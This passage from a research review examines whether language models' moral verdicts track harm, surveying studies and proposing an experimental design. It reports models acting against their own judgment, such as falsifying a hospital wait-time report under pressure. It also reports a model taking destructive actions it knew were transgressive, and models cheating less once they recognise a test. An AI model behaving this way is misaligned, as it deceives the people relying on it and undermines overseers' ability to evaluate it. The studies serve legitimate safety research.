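| 6 | 70% | 70% |
| 7 | 50% | 70% |

Models A and B both help 70% of the time with acts they condemn, but only model A's ratings predict what it does. Model B's ratings could still be accurate if its training to follow instructions overrides them. A researcher could check by reducing the pressure to comply and seeing whether model B then helps less with the acts it rates worst.

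### Condemning an act and helping with it

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* found in its first study that being "bothered" predicted models' wrongness ratings, but perceived harm did not. Its second study tested behaviour by directly asking GPT-5, acting as an agent, to help with taboo but harmless acts. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped with them. It always refused in a control scenario where the user had an explicitly malicious intent.

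GPT-5's refusals may depend on harm more than its ratings do. That would fit Reblitz-Richardson's earlier research on OLMo-3, a small open model, in which refusals drew on only a narrow, harm-related part of the information behind the model's moral judgments. But the control scenario added malice, so GPT-5 may have reacted to the stated intention rather than to expected harm. Separating the two would require testing a harmful request made with good intentions and a malicious request that couldn't hurt anybody.

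A model can also help with an act it judges wrong without contradicting that judgment. A person can think it's wrong to eat a dead pet and still think others should be allowed to. In Study 1, the models were less inclined than people to say someone should prevent such acts, which suggests a similar view.

Other models might have refused more often or less often. The Decoder describes a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle (a duty that holds whatever the consequences). Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused.

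### Self-descriptions and behaviour in 25 models

Earlier comparisons of models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour used personality tests written for people. When answers and behaviour didn't match, the reason could have been that human traits describe models badly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. A factor analysis of 240 items produced five traits, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

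Contreras then gave the models 20 ordinary requests that invited these behaviours and collected 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description with human ratings (95% interval) | Human ratings with AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 |
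| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.51 |

People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions hardly predicted their behavior. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

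Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this. An observed correlation can be no higher than

√(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the criterion)

For guardedness, the highest possible correlation was 0.78, and the observed correlation was −0.14. For verbosity, the highest possible correlation was about 0.56, and the observed correlation was 0.40, or 71% of that maximum. But models that described themselves as verbose didn't reliably write more words (r = 0.12).

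With only 25 models, the intervals for single traits are wide, so a moderate correlation for boldness or responsiveness is still possible. The average is more informative because the upper end of its interval is 0.18.

The choice of judge can also make a questionnaire look better than it is. Self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a single test, without correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, a researcher who used only AI judges would have called this scale valid.

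None of the five is a moral trait, and a model answers the items by describing its own habits. The result is therefore most relevant to other questionnaires based on self-description, like the MFQ-2. It is less relevant to ratings of the nurse's act, which don't describe the model's own conduct.

### Acting against its own judgment

Reblitz-Richardson's study, from October 2026, compared judgment and action in the same situation. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The hospital gets a bonus if emergency patients wait less than 30 minutes on average, and the bonus pays for Dana's job and two others. Last quarter the average was 38 minutes. Dana can report 38, adjust some hand-filled records and report 29, or ask for an extension.

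In one conversation, the model reads about Dana in the third person, reasons, and says which option is right. In another, the model is told it is Dana and must reply with only a letter. OLMo-3 7B consistently judged that the honest report was right. When it played Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

The study had 248 such scenarios, each paired with a version without the pressure (here, the bonus and the threat to Dana's job). Reblitz-Richardson first selected scenarios in which OLMo-3 chose the violating option at least sometimes. In 19% of those with a clear result, the model usually did what it had judged wrong, compared with 10% for the versions without pressure and 58% when an operator ordered the violation. Among scenarios usable in both versions, the pressure raised this rate by 10 percentage points (interval 0 to 19). A more precise measure, based on the probability of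 the violating option, showed an increase of 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6).

The 19% overstates how often OLMo-3 acts this way in general, because the scenarios were selected by the model's own actions. Reblitz-Richardson also tested five models on 586 scenarios that weren't selected this way, asking for only a letter in both conversations. The table shows how much the pressure widened the gap between the models' actions and their judgments.

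| Model | Increase in the gap, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.8 (−2.3 to 0.9) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.8) |

The difference between Tulu 3 and this version of Llama 3.1 comes from post-training, because both started from the same pre-trained network. All five models changed their actions considerably when an operator ordered the violation, so the test could have detected a large gap in any of them.

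These models are small, but there is similar evidence from a much stronger one. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal states indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive when it took them.

### Does harm close the gap?

Reblitz-Richardson preregistered the prediction that, if harm guides a model's actions especially strongly, the gap should be smallest when the violating option would hurt someone. For OLMo-3, the gap was 22% in scenarios about harm to a third party, 22% for honesty, 21% for loyalty against fairness and 14% for forbidden shortcuts. The average gap in the other three kinds of scenario was 4 points smaller than in the harm scenarios, with an interval from 27 points smaller to 16 points larger.

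This null result is weak evidence against a role for harm. The test could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points. OLMo-3 acted against its judgment an average of about 19% of the time in the other three kinds of scenario, so the difference would have been only 19 points even if it had never done so when someone would get hurt. The interval counts against a rate of zero in the harm scenarios, but it is compatible with half the rate in the others.

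On the more precise measure, pressure added 8 points in the honesty scenarios and 12 in the loyalty scenarios, and subtracted 1 in the harm scenarios. These differences are in the predicted direction, but there were only 21 harm scenarios, and the interval for their effect (−9 to 7) includes the overall average of 5.4.

Asking OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 to reason about what was at stake before acting made them choose the rule-breaking option less often. But in most of those scenarios, following the rule was also less harmful. For a follow-up, Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let an absent person suffer a loss. The agent could follow the procedure, openly depart from it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which would be too late to help.

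Reasoning made all three models tested on these scenarios less likely to prevent the loss. OLMo-3's probability of preventing it fell by 7.6 points, while its probability of following the procedure rose by 12.3 points. Llama 3.1's choices shifted mainly towards contacting the approver. GPT-OSS-20B prevented the loss in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with it.

GPT-OSS-20B's separately stated judgments agreed with the actions it took after reasoning in 25 of 31 clear cases, and both favoured the rule over the person who would lose out. This counts against the idea that its verdicts depend simply on the immediate harm an act does. It doesn't rule out a broader concern with harm, which could treat ignoring approval procedures as more damaging in the long run. Two other AI models rated which option was more harmful, and the tested models did not rate harm themselves.

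### Responsibility without consequences

Some apparent gaps between a model's judgments and its actions come from the researcher's assumptions about what a judgment should lead to. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models vignettes about two patients who need the same kidney. Seven of the models were tested both with and without extended reasoning. Patient B had damaged their own health, for example by drinking heavily, and patient A had not. On a five-point scale, the models rated patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, compared with a human average of 4.42.

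When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose patient A. Models chose patient A 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it, and mostly chose to decide at random. They still mostly did so when Hosseini and colleagues asked about the allocation alone.

The models' answers were nevertheless consistent. The models rated it unfair to allocate the kidney according to patient B's behaviour (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people). Some rated patient B highly responsible but chose at random. When these models wrote out their reasoning, most acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models apply a different norm from people. A researcher who used the allocation to validate the responsibility ratings would wrongly reject the ratings.

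The ratings had some connection with the choices. Models rated patient B as much less responsible when patient B had no access to information about the health risks. In that case, models without extended reasoning chose patient A 12.6% of the time, down from 37.4% when patient B knew the risks. Responsibility may therefore have influenced the decision, although fairness usually outweighed it. Both the ratings and the choices were responses to a hypothetical kidney allocation.

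*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh et al., 2026) compared the reasons 13 models gave in six dilemmas with the actions they chose. It classified both by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall (Cramér's V = 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for lower-stage choices. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and people at different stages can choose the same action.

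### When a model recognises a test

Models may also answer differently because they recognise a test. In an early sign of this, Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers became more socially desirable as a questionnaire went on. Contreras describes the bias as stronger in more capable models. On a moral questionnaire, the desirable answer is often the caring one, so a care item could score higher just because it comes late. Asking each item in a fresh conversation prevents this drift, but a model may still recognise a single item as part of a test.

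In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than its other recent models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic also examined the model's internal states during automated audits to look for suspicion it didn't voice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, treating the situation as a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

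A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming task that tempts models to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

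Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted performance substantially in opposite directions.

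This may explain why one line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since "measures agent behaviour" partly reveals what is being tested. The models also differed, and such information may have little effect on some of them. When Reblitz-Richardson presented the scenarios to OLMo-3 as an internal safety evaluation, the extra gap due to pressure didn't detectably change.

None of these comparisons involved ratings of harm, so it is unknown how far such ratings generalise to ordinary use. They may generalise especially poorly, because a model can easily guess what the question "How harmful was this?" is meant to measure. A researcher could tell the model in some conversations that the questions test its respect for privacy, and in others that they test whether it exaggerates harm. If its rating of the nurse changes, the rating depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. The researcher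 could also avoid the rating scale by asking the model to sort a ward's incident reports, including one about the diary, by urgency.

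## What evidence would show that a model's judgments track harm?

The claim that a model's judgments track harm could mean any of four things, ranging from a correlation between two ratings to an explanation of what makes the model act as it does. Evidence for a weaker version of the claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
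| Correlation: more harmful acts get higher wrongness ratings | The ratings rise together across many kinds of act, with each question in its own conversation | No relation across acts that differ widely in harm |
| Sensitivity: wrongness ratings change when only the harm changes | Adding suffering to a story raises the wrongness rating | Added suffering raises the harm rating but not the wrongness rating |
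| Representation: they change because the model represents harm | Altering the model's internal estimate of harm, with the text unchanged, alters the verdict | Altering the estimate changes the harm rating but not the verdict |
| Conduct: this representation governs what the model does | The same alteration changes whether the model helps with the act | The verdict changes and the behaviour doesn't |

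Tak and colleagues provide evidence of the first kind for three families of open models. The other claims need experiments, and a null result counts against a claim only if the experiment could have detected an effect. Suppose a researcher edits the scenario so that the patient gets a three-day migraine, and neither of the model's ratings changes. The model may have failed to register the migraine, so we would learn nothing about whether its verdicts depend on harm.

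### What else changes when harm changes

When a writer makes a story more harmful, the story usually becomes worse in other ways too. A study needs to vary at least four of these separately from harm. In the story of the nurse who reads a sleeping patient's diary, a researcher could add any of these details:

| What the detail adds | Example |
|---|---|
| Suffering | The patient finds out and lies awake for three nights |
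| Injustice | The nurse reads only the diaries of patients she dislikes |
| A broken norm | She is wearing outdoor shoes, which the ward forbids |
| General negativity | The ward smells of sour milk |
| Words that signal harm | Her feet are killing her, and an actor is bleeding on the television |

If the bleeding actor raises the wrongness rating as much as the sleepless nights do, the model is probably reacting to words associated with harm. Some stories should also describe suffering without any of those words, for example by mentioning that the patient hasn't written a line since.

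Cho and colleagues crossed morality with grammar in this way to separate the two. People rated the sentence "I risk me safetys to pulling childs at burning buildings" 8.38 for morality and −6.73 for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. Human ratings can likewise show whether a detail about the ward's smell changes only how unpleasant the story is.

Even a well-chosen detail can change more than the researcher intended. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which raising a product's price in the prompt from $5 to $8 also changed the model's assumptions about competitors' prices and past prices. As a result, its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. Similarly, a model given the detail about three sleepless nights may infer that the diary held a terrible secret. The researcher could state what the diary contained, but that might draw too much attention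 to it. The researcher could also ask, in separate conversations, how private the diary was and what the nurse intended. If the added suffering changes those answers, it has changed more than harm.

### Several traits, several methods

A harm rating also has to measure harm and not the model's habits of answering. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a check that psychologists still use, in which the researcher measures several traits by several methods and examines all the correlations together. They cite an early example of the problem from Edward Thorndike, who found in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63. He thought this was unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every rating.

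Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods, and also more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. The traits should also relate to one another in a similar pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

In their invented example, traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both, but at 0.22 when different methods do. The gap shows how much the shared method inflates the correlation. The two methods' measurements of trait A correlate at 0.57, so trait A passes, though only narrowly on the third requirement, which compares 0.57 with 0.51.

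For a language model, the methods could be a rating scale and a series of choices between two acts ("Which caused more suffering?"), which the researcher converts into a score for each act. These invented correlations across vignettes show how three models might differ:

| Correlation | Distinguishes harm from injustice | Has one general impression | Has a habit of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ratings with harm choices | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
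| Harm ratings with injustice choices | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Harm ratings with injustice ratings | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A researcher who looked only at the first row would approve of the model in the middle column, even though its "harm" scores measure injustice as well as they measure harm. The habit in the last column could be giving higher ratings to longer stories, which would not necessarily affect the model's choices.

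The methods have to differ substantially. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses such a matrix to compare its new scales with a Big Five questionnaire, but both rely on self-description, so high correlations between them could reflect how a model tends to describe itself. The study's comparison of self-reports with rated behaviour is a much better test.

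*AI Psychometrics (2026)* is more favourable to questionnaires. It reports that the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two generations of Llama passed checks of discriminant, predictive and external validity. All but Llama 2 also passed a check of convergent validity, and the newer model in each family did better. But the paper's evidence includes Cronbach's alpha and average variance extracted (the share of the variance in the items that their factor explains), and a habit of answering in a particular way can also raise both.

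The matrix is easier to interpret with vignettes than with people. Campbell and Fiske note that its correlations are easiest to interpret when the traits are unrelated, but researchers can't make people's honesty unrelated to their courtesy. With vignettes, they can add suffering to half of the unjust acts and half of the just ones, so that harm and injustice are unrelated by design. If a model's harm and injustice ratings still correlate strongly, the cause is either the halo effect or the model inferring one from the other.

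### Does more harm make an act more wrong?

If verdicts depend on harm, more harm should usually produce a harsher verdict. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, tested this by asking 426 Americans to rate the wrongness of acts from 0 to 100. They paired harmful acts with "impure" ones and varied the dose of both using the same words or amounts. For example, a person starves a goat either "once" or "frequently", and in the matching item has intercourse with a goat "once" or "frequently". The third study used smaller amounts, such as pushing a thumbtack one millimetre or one centimetre into a classmate's back.

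| Study | Participants | Rise in wrongness with the larger dose, harmful acts | Rise with the larger dose, impure acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

Participants judged the two kinds of act about equally wrong overall, so a difference in severity doesn't explain the result. Rottman and Young conclude that people judge impurity largely by whether any of it occurred, and that harm and purity are distinct in moral thinking.

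The matched wording makes this design useful for testing models. A model should raise both kinds of rating by similar amounts if it reacts to words like "frequently", but by different amounts if it responds to the amount of harm. The researcher would need new items, since a model may have learned the published results.

However, a dose effect isn't a pure sign of harm. In the second and third studies, participants also rated how harmful each act was, and acts with higher harm ratings didn't show larger dose effects (r = −0.21 and 0.08). With only 16 acts, these correlations are very imprecise (the 95% interval around the first is about −0.64 to 0.32). The analysis also used each act's average harmfulness instead of how much harm the larger dose added. Starving a goat frequently may add a lot of perceived harm, while a second act of sacrilege may add little. In that case, wrongness could follow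 perceived harm for both kinds of act, as dyadic morality predicts. A study of models should therefore test whether the items whose harm ratings rise most with dose also show the largest rise in wrongness.

The smallest dose should also get a rating near the middle of the scale, so that larger doses have room to raise it.

### Writing vignettes from a causal template

Writing enough matched stories by hand is slow. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to automate the process, using GPT-4 to fill in a template. The template varied whether the harm was a means to a good outcome or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. This gave eight versions of each of 50 scenarios, or 400 items. In one scenario, an architect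 called Noor renovates a park, which deprives residents of a place they love. In another version of it, a city mandate would have closed the park anyway.

That last contrast is especially useful because the residents lose the park in both versions and only Noor's contribution to the loss changes. People judged the act more permissible when the harm was inevitable, and so did GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. A measure that counted only the suffering in a story would miss this difference, which matters because dyadic harm includes a causal link from the agent to the damage.

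Fränken and colleagues also tested their materials on people first. Eighty participants rated severe harms 1.42 points worse than mild ones on a seven-point scale, which confirmed that the wording conveyed the intended difference in severity. The main experiment used only mild harms, because severe ones can mask other influences, and it covered just 10 of the 50 scenarios. GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects while writing, so a person had to supervise that stage. The two models are long out of date, and current ones may need less supervision, but human checks remain necessary because a model's misunderstanding of harm could end up in the stories used to test it.

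### Reducing harm or avoiding harmful-sounding acts?

A model can appear to care about harm because training has taught it to avoid anything that sounds harmful. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 90 dilemmas designed to separate this habit from the ability to apply a stated priority. Ten models with 4 to 26 billion parameters answered each dilemma both without guidance and with a ranked list of rules. One list put reducing total harm to humans first, and another began with a ban on directly injuring anyone. The paper calls a model "value-coincident" if its usual answer happens to fit the rules, and "value-aware" if it follows the rules even when they conflict with its usual answer.

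The clearest result comes from dilemmas in which one death would save five people. When saving them only required pulling a lever, all ten models pulled it in over 90% of runs. When it required pushing someone off a bridge, nine of the ten mostly did nothing, even when explicitly told to minimise total harm. They also declined to throw someone out of a lifeboat or take a healthy patient's organs. The number of deaths was the same every time, so the models were responding to how the harm came about.

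Singh and colleagues also sorted each combination of model, dilemma and rule list by whether the model chose the best action under the rules. The model was right without guidance in 24% to 28% of combinations, became right when given the rules in 47% to 60%, and stayed wrong in 14% to 27%. Yet giving models the rules raised their average rule-following score by only 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small rise suggests that many of the corrections involved low-priority rules, which carry little weight in the score, or that other answers got worse.

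The benchmark's main finding is that nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm by default. This is based on those nine models scoring higher against one rule list than against another, but Singh and colleagues warn that scores aren't comparable across lists. The contrast between the lever and bridge cases doesn't have this problem.

A refusal to push the bystander may reflect a principle rather than a habit, though. Many people would also refuse because they believe nobody may kill one person to save others. A model that follows the rule about total harm shows that it can identify the less harmful option when told to, but not that its own verdicts depend on harm. CORDA therefore tests an ability that the representation claim requires, but not the claim itself. Its most useful contribution to study design is its use of cases where the act that sounds harmful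 leads to less harm than the alternative.

### A study that could separate the four claims

The following design puts these pieces together. The numbers are illustrative, and no one has yet run a study like it.

The researcher first lists the kinds of act and victim that the claim should cover, then writes 40 new stories about mildly wrong acts from across the list. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026) shows why the stories should be new and contain irrelevant details. None of the six models tested did worse than members of the public at tasks such as identifying the morally relevant features of published vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that mixed those features with irrelevant details.

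Each of the 40 stories can include any combination of the five details in the nurse example, which makes 32 possible versions. Using only the 16 versions with an even number of added details (none, two or four) halves the total to 640 texts. The researcher can still estimate the effect of each detail and each pair, as long as combinations of three or more have no additional effect. People rate the texts first, and the researcher rewrites any story in which a detail changes the wrong rating.

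Six models from different families then answer four questions about every text: how much suffering or loss the act caused, how unfair it was, how unpleasant the setting was, and how wrong the act was. They answer each question in a new conversation, with eight prompt variants per question. Half of the variants ask how acceptable the act was instead of how wrong, to detect any tendency to choose high numbers. With one run per variant, the study collects 122,880 answers.

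One run is enough because the stories and prompts limit precision far more than random sampling does. For V stories, P prompt variants and R runs of one model, the earlier formula for the variance of an estimated effect becomes

Var(b) = τᵥ²/V + τₚ²/P + σₑ²/(4VPR)

The last term is smaller than before because each estimate compares eight versions of a story with eight others. With the same standard deviations (τᵥ = 0.5, τₚ = 0.2 and σₑ = 0.6), four variants with three runs each give a standard error of 0.128. Eight variants with one run each give 0.107 and need a third fewer answers. With eight variants, the study would have 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.3 points.

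The researcher then fits a mixed model, like the earlier one for the effect of tears, to each language model's answers:

wrongness = β₀ + β₁ · suffering + β₂ · injustice + β₃ · broken norm + β₄ · unpleasant setting + β₅ · harm words + β₆ · (suffering × injustice) + story + prompt variant + error

The sensitivity claim requires that suffering raise the rating and that the setting and the harm words have almost no effect on it. To show that an effect is that small, its whole confidence interval should lie within limits chosen in advance, such as ±0.3 points, because a nonsignificant result isn't enough. The claim still holds if injustice and broken norms also raise the rating, since a verdict can depend on more than harm. The β₆ term tests whether suffering affects the rating more, or only, when the act is unjust.

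A smaller set of texts measures the dose effect. The patient has headaches for an hour, a day, a week or a month, and in matching texts the hospital's car park closes for the same periods. Suppose the average wrongness ratings are 4.0, 4.6, 5.1 and 5.5 for the headaches and 4.0, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.1 for the car park. The ratings rise by 0.50 points per step for the headaches and 0.02 for the car park, so duration alone doesn't explain the increase. The models also choose between pairs of acts and write short accounts of the consequences, which adds two methods to Campbell and Fiske's matrix. People or models from other companies should score those accounts, because a model may give higher scores to writing from its own family.

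To test the representation claim, the researcher needs open-weight models. The researcher uses half of the stories to find an internal direction that separates texts the model rates as equally wrong but unequally harmful, so that the direction doesn't simply represent general badness. In the other half, the model reads the version in which the patient suffers, but the researcher fixes its state along that direction at the value from the version without suffering. If the model's verdict depends on this estimate of harm, the suffering should no longer make the model rate the act as worse. The same intervention on random directions, or on a direction for injustice, should have much less effect.

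To test the claim about conduct, the researcher turns the stories into tasks for an AI agent working on a simulated hospital ward. In some tasks, the option that sounds more harmful does less harm. For example, the agent could schedule a painful injection that prevents a week of fever, or let the patient sleep. In others, the gentler option also does less harm. An agent that always chooses the gentler option may be avoiding actions that sound harmful. The researcher then repeats the internal intervention to see whether it changes the agent's choices.

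It helps to ask for judgments and decisions separately, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas (2026)* does. Its templates vary how serious a wrongdoing is and how close the wrongdoer is to the person deciding whether to report it. The prompts cover what would be morally right, what people would do and what the model itself would decide. Adding the question about people to a test of harm judgments would identify stories in which a model's own verdict differs from the one it predicts for others, and these stories are the most informative for deciding whether the model is only predicting human ratings.

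| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Harm and wrongness ratings correlate across the original stories, but adding suffering doesn't raise wrongness | Correlation only |
| Harm words raise wrongness as much as suffering does | The model may be reacting to vocabulary |
| Suffering and larger doses raise wrongness; the setting, harm words and car park don't | Sensitivity to harm, for this model and these kinds of act |
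| Suffering raises wrongness only in unjust acts | Sensitivity to unjust harm |
| Suffering raises wrongness, but harm ratings fail the matrix | The verdict is sensitive to harm, but the harm rating doesn't measure it well |
| Holding the internal estimate fixed removes the effect of suffering on the verdict | The model's representation of harm affects its verdict |
| Holding it fixed changes the harm rating but not the verdict | The estimate behind the harm rating isn't what drives the verdict |
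| The agent chooses the less harmful outcome even when the action sounds harmful, and the intervention changes its choice | The representation also governs conduct in these tasks |
| The agent always chooses the gentler-sounding action | A habit of avoidance or a rule against direct harm |

The results would describe only the six models tested. Outsiders could also test the correlation and sensitivity claims on closed models, but not the two claims that require intervening on a model's internals.

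### Frameworks for validation

Under Lin's dual-validity framework, researchers check whether a score means what they say it means and whether the study's design supports their causal conclusion. More ambitious claims require more evidence. Using a model to classify text requires little more than accuracy and reliability. Describing the model's own behaviour in psychological terms requires evidence of construct validity, and using the model to explain human thinking requires evidence about its internal processes too. This is the most complete of the available frameworks, and it rightly treats measurement and causation together. But the representation claim doesn't fit neatly into it, because a researcher may want to know whether a model uses an estimate of harm without supposing that people use a similar one. In the companion workflow, Lin does recommend disabling components of open-weight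 models to find out how they produce their answers, which is the right kind of evidence for this claim.

Lin also favours instruments designed for language models over ones borrowed from human research. One example is a test by Ma and colleagues that measures how positively or negatively a model treats 5,000 neutral words. The scores correlated at above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model wrote. But designing a test for models doesn't guarantee that it will predict their behaviour. The questionnaire in the study of 25 models was also purpose-built, and it hardly did so. Ma and colleagues' test may have done better partly because it records what a model does with words, which is close to what it is meant to predict. Campbell and Fiske would call agreement between such similar methods closer to reliability than to validity.

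A roadmap published in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others focuses on moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes competence as producing appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations, whereas performance is only producing appropriate answers. May and colleagues want new questions that a model can't have memorised, asked in several formats, with both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, planning a surprise party makes it more acceptable to deceive one's spouse, but the day being Monday does not. The proposed study applies the same idea to harm. Changing such details can show whether a model's judgments are sensitive to them, but ruling out that the model merely predicts human judgments would still require interventions on its internals.

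Few evaluations have come close to these standards. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as human judgments, and only 23 examined whether models could tell which facts of a case mattered. Seven used established psychometric tests, and the survey found little work on new tests designed for models.

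### Is this asking more of models than of people?

Human moral psychology rarely meets this standard either. Campbell and Fiske looked for correlation matrices that covered several traits and several methods, but they found few, and the results were mostly poor. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A study of officers' leadership compared self-ratings with subordinates' ratings on 11 traits. For only one trait, the correlation between the two sources was higher than every correlation between different traits across those sources. Psychologists have also never held a person's estimate of harm fixed while the person read about a weeping patient.

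The objection succeeds against the common argument that a correlation between harm and wrongness ratings reflects imitation in a model but shows that perceived harm explains people's judgments. If the correlation is not enough to show that a model condemns acts because they seem harmful, it is not enough to show this about people. Researchers would need further evidence about people to interpret the two correlations differently.

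This doesn't justify a lower standard for models. Models are trained to predict text that includes millions of people's moral judgments, so the rival explanation, that the answers only predict human ratings, is much more plausible for a model than for a person. The better tests are also far more practical with models, because a model can judge each of the 16 versions of the nurse's story in a fresh conversation.
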